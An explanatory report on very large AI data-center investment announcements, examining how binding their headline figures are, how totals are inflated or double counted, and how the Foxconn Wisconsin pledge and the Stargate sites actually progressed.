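# Announcements of Very Large AI Data-Center Investments: What They Commit, What Gets Built, and How Governments, Markets and Rivals Respond

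## What an infrastructure announcement is and what can make it binding

An AI infrastructure announcement is a public statement of a company's or government's plans to build, lease or pay for data centers, the warehouse-like buildings full of specialized chips that train and run AI models. Since January 2025, these announcements have included sums of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, or amounts of electrical power in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The headline figure, whether in dollars or gigawatts, may represent a signed contract, a hope, or a mixture of the two.

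A reader of an investment announcement needs to know who must pay what, to whom, by when, and what happens if they do not. On September 22, 2025, the chip designer Nvidia and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced a plan to deploy at least 10 GW of Nvidia systems. Nvidia wrote that it "intends to invest up to $100 billion" in OpenAI as each gigawatt came into service (NVIDIA, 2025). The companies identified the payer and the payee, but they gave a date only for the first gigawatt, the second half of 2026, and named no consequence for missing it. Ten weeks later Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors, "We still haven't completed a definitive agreement" (Fortune, 2025).

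### What can stand behind a headline figure

The table ranks the eight kinds of backing found for these figures from weakest to strongest, based on what a backer usually loses if it withdraws.

| Backing | Who can enforce it | How a backer gets out |
|---|---|---|
| Stated intention | Nobody | Says no more about it |
| Letter of intent | Usually nobody; the other party, where there is a duty to negotiate in good faith | Lets the talks lapse |
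| Capital spending forecast | Nobody; investors can sue over some knowingly false ones | Gives a lower forecast next quarter |
| Conditional lease | The landlord, once the conditions hold | Points to a condition that failed, such as grid power or a delivery date |
| Definitive agreement | Either party, in court | Uses a termination clause, renegotiates, or pays damages |
| Minimum-spend contract | The supplier, with its lenders pressing | Shows that the supplier did not deliver, or goes bankrupt |
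| Guarantee | The landlord or lender who holds it | Waits for it to expire, or shows that its conditions do not hold |
| Money already spent | Nobody needs to | Sells the asset or writes it off |

The order is rough, especially for letters of intent. A letter of intent states what the parties plan to agree, usually without obliging them to agree to it. The journalist Peers, in *Why Investors Shouldn’t Panic About Nvidia’s Commitments*, called such letters "not worth the paper they’re written on" and pointed out that Nvidia and OpenAI had since abandoned the partnership described in theirs. That is a fair description of most letters, but a Delaware case shows how a party can bind itself through its own words.

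In 2006 two drug companies, SIGA Technologies and PharmAthene, drew up a term sheet for a drug license with the footer "Non Binding Terms". They then signed a loan agreement and a merger agreement, both of which required them to negotiate a license in good faith along the lines of that sheet if the merger fell through. After SIGA's finances improved, it ended the merger and asked for $100 million upfront, where the sheet had $6 million. The Delaware Supreme Court held in 2013 that SIGA had broken its duty to negotiate in good faith and that PharmAthene could claim expectation damages, which would put it in the position the finished deal would have (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2013). New York's courts have allowed only reliance damages, which repay the injured party's actual costs. For a data center the difference could be enormous, since expectation damages might include years of lost rent, while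 reliance damages might cover only the bills from lawyers and engineers.

Even a duty to negotiate in good faith does not oblige a party to build anything. It stops a party from "renouncing the deal, abandoning the negotiations", as the court put it in a passage quoted in Potter Anderson's *SIGA Tech., Inc. v. PharmAthene, Inc*, or from insisting on terms that contradict the preliminary ones. The deal can still fail if the parties honestly disagree. Some letters also bind the parties to confidentiality or exclusivity, Wharton Magazine notes, but the deal itself remains unenforceable. Nvidia mentioned neither kind of duty when it announced the OpenAI letter. In a later quarterly filing, quoted in TechRadar's *Nvidia admits the $100bn 'biggest AI infrastructure project in history' OpenAI deal*, it warned investors that there was "no assurance that we will enter into definitive agreements".

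A capital spending forecast is a listed company's statement of what it expects to spend on buildings and equipment. Legally, it is weaker than a letter with a good-faith clause. Under the U.S. Code, a projection of capital expenditures counts as a forward-looking statement. Investors who sue over one will generally lose if the company labeled it as such and attached meaningful warnings, or if they cannot prove that the executive behind it knew it was false. Nvidia's OpenAI release ends with a long paragraph of such warnings, and the $100 billion is the first item. The company has no duty under this provision to update its forecast. The protection does not cover formal financial statements or statements made in an initial public offering, so figures in those places deserve more trust. In practice, a forecast is firmer than most letters because shareholders can quickly check it against the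 actual spending that a listed company reports every quarter.

Courts can enforce leases and other signed contracts, but the obligations often begin later than the headline suggests. In August 2026 NVIDIA (2026) announced that SB Energy, a developer owned by the Japanese investment group SoftBank, would build a campus in Pike County, Ohio, and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. The first buildings should open in 2028. Under a lease of this kind, a tenant ordinarily owes no rent until the landlord hands over a working building. When the parties signed, SB Energy had not yet settled what mix of equity and debt would pay for the buildings, according to Rooprai and Bautzer in *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*. A definitive agreement, meaning a signed contract that a court can enforce, also binds the parties only to its terms. OpenAI is to be the customer for 8 GW in Ohio, but Nvidia's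 support covers only 4.25 GW, and Nvidia has the option to support the rest.

Minimum-spend, or "take-or-pay", contracts go further, because the buyer pays a set amount whether or not it uses the computing capacity. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, sells most of its capacity this way, on contracts that last about five years on average. It also borrows against them, according to its *2025 Annual Report*, so its lenders also have reason to want customers held to them. At the end of 2025 it had $60.7 billion of remaining performance obligations, the accounting line for revenue under contract but not yet earned, against $5.1 billion of revenue that year. CoreWeave counts this backlog "subject to the satisfaction of delivery and availability of service requirements", so a late or faulty data center can release the customer. Much of the capacity could still be late, since only a little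 over 850 megawatts (MW) of the company's 3.1 GW of contracted power, less than a third, was running at that date.

Any such contract depends on the buyer's ability to pay, so it may be backed by a guarantee, a third party's promise to cover losses if the tenant or borrower does not pay. Nvidia's guarantee for the Ohio campus is capped at $105 billion, and Universal Asset Owners' *NVIDIA capped it at $105bn. The power is 92% gas* (2026) quotes the main terms from Nvidia's regulatory filing. If OpenAI becomes insolvent or stops paying, SB Energy finds another tenant or sells, and Nvidia pays the difference between what SB Energy recovers and a guaranteed minimum value. For example, if the minimum were $10 billion and a replacement lease were worth $7 billion, Nvidia would owe $3 billion. Nvidia may also take over the lease, and it owes nothing on a building that SB Energy has not made ready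 for service, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA, SB Energy Partner for 8 GW AI Data Center Campus*. The guarantee ends after 20 years, or sooner if OpenAI terminates the lease or earns a satisfactory credit rating.

So the $105 billion is a ceiling on a debt that does not yet exist, and nobody has spent it. According to The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI’s rent. It is backing the buildings*, Nvidia is insuring the value of the buildings rather than everything OpenAI owes. OpenAI has promised to repay Nvidia for any payout, but the failure that would trigger a payout would also leave OpenAI least able to repay it. As Universal Asset Owners also point out, Nvidia's own revenue depends on demand for AI computing, so Nvidia is likely to be poorest when OpenAI fails.

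Money already spent backs an announcement without needing a court to enforce it. Outsiders can also check this backing most easily, because cleared land and rooftop cooling units show up in satellite images. But the spending tends to come late. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chips and data centers, finds that some flagship multi-gigawatt projects are announced before their backers have ordered the equipment with the longest delivery times, and that more than four years can pass between buying land and delivering a data center. Even a construction site does not guarantee that a project will be finished. Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater data center in Wisconsin in January 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which describes how that research group follows large sites through satellite images and permits.

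### How headline figures grow

The easiest way to make an announced sum larger is to add up many years of payments. *Giga Energy signs USD $1 billion Texas data centre lease* (Bacudo, 2026) reports a deal that the developer signed in November 2026 for a 60 MW site. The lease runs for ten years, so the tenant pays about $100 million a year. The $100 billion that Nvidia announced for OpenAI had no end date, so no one can say in any given year that the money is late.

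The phrase "up to" has a similar effect. The headline figure is then a maximum, which sometimes includes money the backers would have to borrow. In 2024, Microsoft, the asset manager BlackRock and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX announced a fund with $30 billion of capital, which they said could reach $100 billion with borrowing, according to Axios' *AI infrastructure's all-out spending spree* (2025). On those figures, lenders who had not yet agreed to lend would supply 70% of the $100 billion.

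Companies also fold existing plans into new totals. *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, which Nvidia published with the Ohio deal, puts the company's opportunity with OpenAI at roughly $600 billion through 2030. That figure rests on 16 GW of computing, of which about 12 GW is "existing and planned commitments", with no split between the two. The rest depends on Nvidia taking up its option in Ohio. For a government weighing a subsidy or an investor revising a share price, only additional investment matters, meaning spending that would not have happened without the announcement or the policy credited with it. They cannot work out that amount from a total that combines existing commitments with planned and optional ones.

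Adding up announcements can also count the same spending twice, because the landlord, tenant and chip supplier of one campus can each announce the project. In Ohio, SB Energy can report its spending on buildings, OpenAI its rent over 20 years, and Nvidia the $150 billion to $200 billion of revenue it expects from each generation of chips on the first 4.25 GW. The rent repays the cost of the buildings, so adding the two counts the buildings twice. Japan's $33.3 billion contribution to the site's power plants is also part of a trade and investment agreement with the United States. Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, said that some data-center deals, which he did not name, looked "like they're maybe double counting", Wccftech reported.

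In a circular payment, a chip supplier invests in a customer that spends the money on the supplier's chips, so the same sum appears as both an investment and a sale. Axios' *AI's trillion-dollar data center bet* (2025) repeated a television journalist's joke that the money in the first Nvidia and OpenAI deal went from Nvidia through OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle and back to Nvidia. Nvidia says the Ohio guarantee is not circular because OpenAI will pay the lease, but people could still add overlapping figures together.

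Headline investment figures also overstate the local benefit, because most of the money spent on an AI data center buys equipment made elsewhere. Epoch AI's cost model assigns about two thirds of the total ($26 billion of every $38 billion) to servers and networking, and the most advanced chips in them come largely from factories in Taiwan. A $10 billion data center therefore leaves roughly $3 billion for land, construction and utility works, and not all of that goes to local firms. Data centers also create few permanent jobs. Giga Energy expects 24 at its Texas site, after about 300 during construction.

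### Dollars, gigawatts and chips

Announcements give a project's size in dollars, gigawatts or numbers of chips, and it is easy to make mistakes when converting between them. Much of the confusion arises because "gigawatt" can refer to at least two things. IT power is what the computers and their network draw. Total facility power also includes cooling, lighting and electrical losses, and Epoch AI puts it 20% to 50% higher. The 99 data centers in Epoch AI's database in December 2026 had 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power. In Ohio, SoftBank and SB Energy plan 10 GW of power generation to run 8 GW of computers, so the same project can be described as 10 GW or 8 GW.

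The cost of a gigawatt depends on whether it measures IT power or facility power. Epoch AI estimates $38 billion for a gigawatt of IT power and typically about $30 billion for a gigawatt of facility power, because some facility power runs chillers instead of servers. Estimates differ even for IT power alone. Nvidia's expected revenue in Ohio works out to $35 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt of IT power for its own products, well above Epoch AI's estimate of $26 billion for all servers and networking. Later, more expensive generations of chips might explain the gap, although Epoch AI has found that the cost of AI chips per watt has barely changed so far. Any conversion from gigawatts to dollars will probably be off by a third or more.

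The graphics processors (GPUs) that do the calculations use less than half the power that reaches the site. In an analysis of Nvidia's GB200 systems, Epoch AI multiplied three overhead factors: 1.53 for the other parts inside a server, 1.14 for equipment between servers, and 1.4 for cooling and the rest of the building. The product is 2.44, so a gigawatt at the meter leaves about 410 MW for the GPUs. These power figures are peak capacities, and average consumption is typically 60% to 80% of peak.

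Chip counts can be ambiguous, even though they look more concrete than power figures. Nvidia's GB200 is a "superchip" that contains two B200 GPUs, and the GB200 NVL72 is a server that contains 72 of them. An announcement of "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" could therefore mean 50,000 GPUs, 100,000 or 3.6 million. In Epoch AI's experience, it usually means 50,000. Chips of different makes also do different amounts of work for the same electricity, so a site with more power can have less computing capacity. Amazon's site for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1,037 MW of IT power and the computing capacity of about 818,000 H100s, an older Nvidia GPU that serves as a common yardstick. Oracle's site for OpenAI at Abilene, Texas, has only 824 MW but the capacity of about 1,019,000 H100s.

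### Costly signals, cheap talk and the cost of leaving

Outsiders seldom see the contracts, so they have to judge a backer's means and intentions from what it does in public. Employers face a similar problem when every applicant claims to be able. Michael Spence showed in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) that a degree can identify the able applicants even if it teaches nothing, provided that it is enough easier for them to earn that only they find it worth the effort. A non-refundable deposit on gas turbines can work the same way for a data center. A backer with financing and customers gives up little by paying it, since it would have bought the turbines anyway, while a backer without financing and customers risks losing all of it. The deposit is a costly signal, an act that is informative because a backer without the means or intention to build would find it too expensive. Outsiders learn very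 little from a press release, because it costs next to nothing and both kinds of backer will issue one.

A signal is evidence about a company only if that company bears the cost. Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio is decent evidence that Nvidia expects the site to hold its value and badly wants to sell chips there. The guarantee is weaker evidence about OpenAI's finances, and might even suggest they are weak, since a tenant with strong credit would not need one.

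Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker can make or abandon without penalty, and it can still be informative. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an informed speaker and a listener who want somewhat different things. The speaker can still convey something credible, but only imprecisely ("a large site" rather than "7.4 gigawatts"). The further their interests diverge, the less precise the message becomes, until the listener can't believe any of it. An AI company that tells its landlord which year it will need a building mostly shares the landlord's interest in having the building ready that year. The same company has much more reason to exaggerate to a minister who can grant permits, or to a rival it hopes to discourage.

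Whether a backer finishes what it announced is a separate matter from whether anyone believed it. At any point it can compare finishing with stopping. If it finishes, it gains the benefit still to come (B) and pays the cost still to pay (C). If it stops, it bears the exit cost (X): cancellation fees, guarantees that fall due, bills that it must pay anyway and cannot recover, and damage to its reputation. It completes the project when

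B − C > −X

Money already spent affects the decision through C, which shrinks as construction proceeds. It is not counted in B or X because it is gone whichever way the backer decides. A good resale market makes abandoning the project more attractive, since whatever the backer could get for a half-finished site reduces its exit cost. In practice, companies often delay or shrink a project instead of dropping it, and they can make the same comparison for each building or phase.

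Suppose a company announces a $10 billion data center, expecting it to bring in $12 billion after running costs, in today's money. A year later demand has weakened and the company expects only $7 billion. If it has signed only a letter of intent, and backing out would do $100 million of damage to its reputation, it would lose $3 billion by finishing and $0.1 billion by stopping, so it stops. Now suppose $4 billion of the cost is a minimum-spend contract with a chip supplier. The company must pay this even if it never builds, and it cannot resell the contract. Stopping would now lose it $4.1 billion, while finishing would still lose $3 billion, so it finishes the project even though it regrets starting it.

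Suppose instead that the company has no such contract but has already spent $4 billion on a half-built site that nobody wants to buy. Finishing costs another $6 billion and brings $7 billion of benefit, so the company carries on, although the project as a whole will lose $3 billion. If a buyer then offers $2 billion for the site, selling brings in $1.9 billion after subtracting the cost of the embarrassment, while finishing brings in only $1 billion. The company sells, and the data center may still be built under another name.

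## Foxconn in Wisconsin: a $10 billion pledge from 2017

On July 26, 2017, President Donald Trump and Terry Gou, the head of the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer Foxconn, announced at the White House that Foxconn would build a $10 billion factory in Wisconsin to make LCD panels, the flat screens in televisions and computer monitors. Foxconn promised to invest the money over four years and create 3,000 jobs "with the potential to grow to 13,000", according to *Apple Supplier Foxconn Will Build a $10 Billion Factory in Wisconsin* (Shepardson, 2017). The pledge predates the AI boom, but it is old enough for state auditors to have counted the results, and Microsoft now runs an AI data center on land that local governments bought for Foxconn.

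Trump credited his election for the investment, saying, "If I didn't get elected, he would not be spending $10 billion" (*Trump hails $10 bn investment from Apple supplier Foxconn*, 2017). But Foxconn had already said in June that it planned a display factory of that size in the United States, and seven states had competed for its investments. Wisconsin's incentives probably influenced the factory's location more than Foxconn's decision to plan one.

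### How the state contract worked

In November 2017 the Wisconsin Economic Development Corporation (WEDC) signed a 15-year contract to give Foxconn up to $2.85 billion in refundable tax credits. Wisconsin would pay Foxconn in cash for any credits that exceeded its state income tax. According to the Wisconsin Legislative Audit Bureau's *Electronics and Information Technology Manufacturing Zone Program* (2018), Foxconn could earn up to $1.5 billion for hiring, at 17% of each eligible worker's wages up to $100,000, or $10,200 a year for a worker earning $60,000. It could earn up to $1.35 billion more for building, at 15% of what it invested. To earn any job credits, Foxconn needed at least 260 eligible jobs at the end of 2018, 1,820 at the end of 2020 and 10,400 from 2027.

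Incentives of this kind are called pay-on-performance because the government owes nothing until the jobs and buildings exist. But Foxconn could collect every dollar with 10,400 jobs and $9 billion of investment, less than it had announced, and job credits it failed to earn in one year carried forward to later years. The contract's clause for recovering credits already awarded was also weak, because Foxconn would not have to repay credits for jobs it cut during the first five years.

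That weakness cost Wisconsin nothing, because Foxconn never earned a credit under the original contract. Foxconn reported 189 jobs for 2018, and WEDC accepted 113 of them, according to the Wisconsin Legislative Audit Bureau's 2019 report. For 2019, WEDC provisionally counted 281 jobs, against a minimum of 520, and $202.4 million of investment. It then refused all credits on the broader ground that Foxconn had not started to build the plant specified in the contract, a "Generation 10.5" factory for very large screens.

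This definition of the project probably saved the state money. Under the rules in the Wisconsin Legislative Audit Bureau's 2020 report, the job shortfall alone would have reduced the investment credits available for 2019 but not eliminated them. If the contract had covered any factory on the site, Foxconn might have collected about $30 million, 15% of what it had invested. Independent checks on the payroll also mattered. An accounting firm sampled 93 of the employees Foxconn had listed for 2019 and found that 25 had not used their badges to enter its buildings on at least five days that year.

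### What local governments paid up front

The tax credits were only part of the public cost. A factory also needed land, sewers, water and roads, and governments had to pay for most of these long before they knew whether Foxconn would open one.

Mount Pleasant, the village Foxconn chose, had an annual budget of just over $15 million. According to Urban Milwaukee's *What Foxconn Will Cost Taxpayers*, the village and Racine County approved a $911 million spending plan, about 60 times that budget, which officials later cut to $808 million. They created a tax incremental district, which lets a municipality borrow for public works and repay the debt from the extra property tax that new buildings bring in, but the debt remains if the buildings are never built. Village and county debt for the district was $350 million at the end of 2018.

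Spending to prepare the site did not depend on how many people Foxconn hired. By 2022 the village had paid more than $152 million for 132 properties and $7.9 million to relocate people, according to Hamilton Consulting's *Foxconn qualifies for $8.6 million in Wisconsin tax credits*. It had spent another $166.8 million on contractors, mostly for water and sewer works. The state spent $168 million on roads, and a transmission company put in power lines and a substation at a cost of $257 million including interest, according to Urban Milwaukee's *The True Costs of New Foxconn Deal*.

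The village of Mount Pleasant also agreed to pay the neighboring city of Racine's water utility for any shortfall if Foxconn used less than the seven million gallons a day it had requested. The bill for 2019 and 2020 came to more than $1 million, according to Urban Milwaukee's *Mount Pleasant Charged For Foxconn Water Shortfall*.

Some residents lost homes they had not wanted to sell. Kelly Gallaher had at first hoped the factory would bring manufacturing back, but she told Fortune (2022) that she turned against the project after learning that the village was threatening to seize her neighbors' land. Wisconsin Public Radio found in state records that, in some cases, the state had changed or dropped its road plans before crews demolished the houses in the path of the planned roads. The village's project director replied that the need for the land had not changed and that owners had received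 140% of the appraised value of their homes.

Under its definitive development agreement with the local governments, attached to Racine County's *Resolution No. 2017-82* (2017), Foxconn "will invest approximately $10 billion" over about seven years, three years longer than it had announced. Other clauses gave the governments more practical protection. Foxconn paid $60 million in advance for land and accepted special assessments (extra charges on its property) of about $7.3 million a year. It also promised to pay property tax from 2023 to 2047 as if its campus were worth at least $1.4 billion, whatever it built. Racine County obtained a $135 million guarantee from a Foxconn affiliate when the municipalities issued their first bonds.

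The state backed 40% of the local debt with a "moral obligation" pledge, which says that it expects to pay but does not legally require it to. Wisconsin therefore carried the risk on its roads and some of the risk on the local debt. The village and county carried the rest and depended on Foxconn staying solvent.

The minimum-value clause works like a minimum-spend contract. At recent tax rates, Foxconn owes about $22 million a year on $1.4 billion of property, or roughly $550 million over 25 years. That is enough to cover much of the municipalities' debt, but it is only about a twentieth of the price of the factory, which was far too little to make Foxconn finish a $10 billion plant that it no longer expected to be profitable.

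### What Foxconn built and what the state paid

Foxconn built a nearly million-square-foot building that it had started as the display factory, a smaller manufacturing center, an office building and a glass globe that houses a data center. It never made the large LCD panels there. In April 2021, WEDC and Foxconn replaced the original terms with a six-year contract. Foxconn now expected to invest about $672 million and create 1,454 jobs by the end of 2025, a reduction that Feyen (2021), in *Feyen Votes to Solidify Foxconn’s Future in Wisconsin*, attributed to "market changes". The maximum credit fell to $80 million, and the state could now recover all of it if Foxconn defaulted, according to FOX6 News' *Details of new Foxconn, Wisconsin tax credit and jobs deal*.

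Governor Tony Evers, who had criticized the original deal before he defeated the governor who signed it, said the new contract would save taxpayers $2.77 billion (Office of Gov. Tony Evers, *Gov. Evers Announces Renegotiated Foxconn Contract to Save Taxpayers $2.77 Billion*). That figure is the old maximum minus the new one. Wisconsin was not going to pay the old maximum, because Foxconn had earned none of it and was not building the factory that would have qualified. Robin Vos, the Republican speaker of the State Assembly, had argued that renegotiation could only make the deal worse for the state, and he had a point about the cash. Foxconn's 579 eligible jobs in 2020 would have earned it nothing under the old contract, which required 1,820, but they qualified it for $28.8 million under the new one.

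Still, the old contract had more than a decade left, and Foxconn could have tried to revive the factory or sue over the refusals. The change also ended Foxconn's eligibility for a separate $100 million local grant (Village of Mount Pleasant, *Answers to Submitted Public Questions*, 2022), though Foxconn probably would not have met the grant's conditions.

The table gives job counts at the end of each year. The figures come from state audits, including the Wisconsin Legislative Audit Bureau's January and December 2022 reports, and, for later years, from Wisconsin Public Radio and WEDC (2025). The minimums from 2020 onward are those of the new contract.

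| Year | Minimum jobs | Eligible jobs | Credits awarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 260 | 113 | None |
| 2019 | 520 | 281, provisionally | None |
| 2020 | 481 | 579 | $28.8 million |
| 2021 | 747 | 768 | $8.6 million |
| 2022 | 918 | 1,029 | $6.3 million |
| 2023 | 1,042 | 1,114 | $8.75 million |
| 2024 | 1,163 | 1,242 | $10.5 million |

By the end of 2024, Foxconn had invested nearly $717 million, about 7% of the $10 billion. It had created 41% of the 3,000 jobs it had firmly promised, or just under 10% of the 13,000 it had described as potential. The state had awarded Foxconn $62.9 million, about 2% of the maximum under the first contract. That is roughly $51,000 per job, compared with the $219,000 per job the state would have paid for 13,000 jobs under that contract.

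Foxconn now makes data servers in Mount Pleasant, and demand for them has led it to expand the project again. In November 2025 WEDC approved a second amendment, under which Foxconn is to invest another $569 million and can earn up to $96 million in credits in total. If Foxconn meets the new targets, by the end of 2029 it will have invested $1.2 billion and created 2,616 jobs, or 12% of the investment and 20% of the jobs it pledged in 2017.

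### Microsoft and the prepared site

In spring 2023 Microsoft agreed to buy 315 acres of the land set aside for Foxconn, for about $50 million, and planned a $1 billion data center there. That November it sought another 1,030 acres in the district. According to *Microsoft Datacenter Footprint Expansion* (2023), a fact sheet from RCEDC, the county's development agency, Microsoft promised that its property on the Foxconn land would be worth at least $1.4 billion by 2028, and the municipalities kept the right to buy land back if it did not build on time. Microsoft raised its plan to $3.3 billion in May 2024, and in September 2025 it added $4 billion for a second data center.

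Microsoft (2026) announced in June that the first was fully operational, ahead of schedule, with nearly 550 full-time employees on site. The second should open in 2028. In July Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026) put the campus at 369 MW of IT power and estimated its capital cost at $14 billion. That is more than four times what Microsoft had announced for the first phase, probably because the estimate includes the servers, most of which Microsoft's figure leaves out. By that estimate, the site has attracted more than the $10 billion Foxconn pledged, though from a different company and for a different product.

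Foxconn missed every target in its announcement, though preparing the site may still have been worthwhile. Foxconn and Microsoft together employ about 1,800 people there, 14% of the 13,000 jobs that Foxconn pledged.

There is a good case for the prepared site, based on property tax. The Village of Mount Pleasant's *Annual Tax Incremental District Report* (2025) reports that taxable value had grown by $1.7 billion by January 2025, from a base of $30 million. Foxconn's area accounts for only $410 million of that growth, while the area with Microsoft's first data center accounts for $939 million. The village expects to pay off the remaining village and county debt by 2033. Its taxpayers will probably recover what the village borrowed, which looked doubtful in 2021.

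But the pledge deserves only part of the credit. Nobody in 2017 was preparing the land for AI, and much of it lay unused for about five years while the municipalities paid interest. The village had also tried and failed to attract the chip maker Intel. Microsoft presumably valued a large site with power and water nearby, but it might have come to Wisconsin anyway, as the developers of the separate Stargate site at Port Washington did. The village's accounts also leave out the $168 million the state spent on roads and the losses of people who did not want to move.

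Microsoft's arrival has also reduced what Foxconn's failure costs Foxconn. Foxconn's campus was worth less than $1.4 billion, so the company paid the village $14.3 million in 2024 and $15 million in 2025 to make up the missing tax (Conquest-Ware, 2026, *Foxconn Paid Mount Pleasant $15 Million Make-Up Fee in 2025*). These payments stop once the Foxconn and Microsoft areas together have gained $2 billion in value, which the village expects after 2026. The village has already used money from Microsoft's land purchases to credit Foxconn with its $60 million advance and $10.7 million of special assessments. Between 2033 and 2038, it also expects to return the remaining special assessments and all of the make-up payments, about $126 million, without interest.

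## Stargate in the United States: $500 billion announced, and what stands

On January 21, 2025, the day after his second inauguration, President Trump hosted another investment announcement at the White House, with a headline figure 50 times Foxconn's. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) introduced a new company that "intends to invest $500 billion over the next four years" in data centers for OpenAI in the United States. OpenAI was firmer about the first fifth: "We will begin deploying $100 billion immediately." It also promised hundreds of thousands of American jobs.

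Most of the $500 billion was therefore a stated intention, the weakest kind of backing. The partners were still looking for sites "as we finalize definitive agreements", so they had not yet signed many of the contracts that would oblige anyone to pay.

### Who was to pay, own and operate

Four investors were to provide the first equity: SoftBank, OpenAI, the Abu Dhabi fund MGX, and Oracle, a software company that also rents out computing capacity. SoftBank took "financial responsibility" and OpenAI "operational responsibility". SoftBank's head, Masayoshi Son, became Stargate's chairman. OpenAI did not say how much each investor would put in, or who would own the buildings and the chips. Only OpenAI would use the data centers, according to Data Center Dynamics.

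Microsoft joined as a technology partner but not as an investor. On the same day, it announced that it was giving up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider for a right of first refusal on new capacity, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI could go elsewhere if Microsoft could not meet its needs, which left OpenAI much freer to buy computing from Oracle.

Within hours, Elon Musk, who ran a competing AI company and was advising Trump at the time, wrote on X that the backers did not have the money and that SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that Musk was wrong and invited him to visit the first site, where work was already under way.

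Altman's reply did not really answer Musk's charge, since a construction site in Texas does not prove that anyone has $100 billion. But the charge was less damaging than it sounded, because developers seldom hold the full cost of a project in cash when they start. They usually borrow against signed leases as the buildings go up. Outsiders needed to see the leases, but the partners had not finished negotiating them.

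The Texas site was also poor evidence of additional investment. Data Center Dynamics said it was probably Oracle's existing project at Abilene, leased from the developer Crusoe. Construction there began in the second quarter of 2024, at least six months before the announcement, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). Oracle's founder, Larry Ellison, said at the White House that 10 data centers were under construction. He was probably counting individual buildings at Abilene, because according to Epoch AI, work at every other Stargate site started in the third quarter of 2025 or later.

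### From one company to many contracts

In July 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the new company had not completed a deal for any data center. Its short-term goal had shrunk to one small site by the end of the year, probably in Ohio. The same week, OpenAI announced that it would develop another 4.5 GW with Oracle, bringing the total "under development", including Abilene, to more than 5 GW. The two accounts are compatible because OpenAI had made the agreement directly with Oracle, while the Journal was describing the venture that SoftBank was supposed to finance.

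OpenAI had also changed its wording. In January it had said it intended to invest $500 billion, and had given no figure in gigawatts. It now described that plan as a "commitment" to put $500 billion into 10 GW. The gigawatt target was more useful to outsiders, who can estimate a site's power from satellite images and permits but cannot see how much has been spent on it.

In September 2025 OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank named five more sites. They put Stargate's plans at nearly 7 GW of capacity and more than $400 billion of investment over three years, and expected to secure the full 10 GW by the end of the year. According to Epoch AI's dates, construction had begun that summer at two of the five sites and had not started at the other three.

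By then "Stargate" had become a name for several separate arrangements. Based on the companies' 2025 announcements, Epoch AI expects Oracle to own the computing hardware at five of the seven sites and SoftBank at the other two. At Abilene and in New Mexico, Oracle rents the campus from a developer and supplies computing to OpenAI. OpenAI has agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle in total.

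The separate contracts spread the risk differently from the January plan, in which a single company with four shareholders would have raised the money and borne the losses. Now OpenAI owes Oracle for computing, and Oracle owes the developer rent. If OpenAI could not pay, Oracle would probably still owe rent on buildings full of chips it had bought for one customer. SoftBank's "financial responsibility", which originally covered the whole project, is now much closer to responsibility for its own sites.

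OpenAI moved further in this direction in 2026. Its data-center chief, Chris Malone, left as the company shifted from Stargate toward leasing capacity from cloud providers, according to Compute Forecast's *OpenAI's Chris Malone Departs as Data Center Strategy Shifts*. Compute Forecast is a small trade outlet, but other reports fit its account. *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) reported that by September both companies were looking for sites of just 20 to 30 MW to use while the gigawatt projects lagged. OpenAI would need 40 sites of 30 MW to match the planned size of Abilene.

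After candidates who favor restrictions on data centers won in the November U.S. midterm elections, OpenAI discussed revising how much capacity it expected to have in 2027, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026). On November 5, Deutscher's *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (2026) reported that the company had also announced new commitments on energy, water and infrastructure costs. Three days later, *OpenAI To Press Ahead With Data-Center Expansion Despite Midterm Sweep* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle, reported that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had said the expansion would continue. OpenAI could continue building while expecting less of the capacity to arrive in 2027.

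### The seven sites

In April 2026 Epoch AI counted 0.6 GW running at Abilene and more than 9 GW planned across seven sites. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of total facility power, including cooling, and the latest signs of progress at each site. The campus in Pike County, Ohio, that OpenAI agreed to lease in August 2026 is not among the seven.

| Site | Developer | Planned power | Construction began | Projected completion | Latest sign of progress |
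|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe | 1.2 GW | Q2 2024 | Q3 2026 | 0.6 GW running in April 2026, and more since |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | 2.0 GW | Q3 2025 | Q4 2028 | Roofing of the first of ten buildings, April 2026 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | Stack | 2.2 GW | Q4 2025 | Q4 2028 | Structural work in June 2026, with crews still on site in October |
| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy | 1.2 GW | Q3 2025 | Q4 2028 | Steel frame and roof of the first building, March 2026 |
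| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | 1.3 GW | Q1 2026 | Q4 2028 | Foundations, February 2026 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | 1.4 GW | Q4 2025 | Q4 2028 | Foundations of the first building, March 2026 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank and Foxconn | Under 0.3 GW | Q4 2025 | Unknown | Some land cleared, February 2026 |

Abilene is the strongest evidence that the partners can finish the projects they start. In April, four of its eight buildings were running, and Crusoe says each building holds 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs. Epoch AI has since put the site's computing capacity at the equivalent of about a million H100s. Epoch had projected that capacity for all eight buildings, so the original project is probably complete or very nearly complete.

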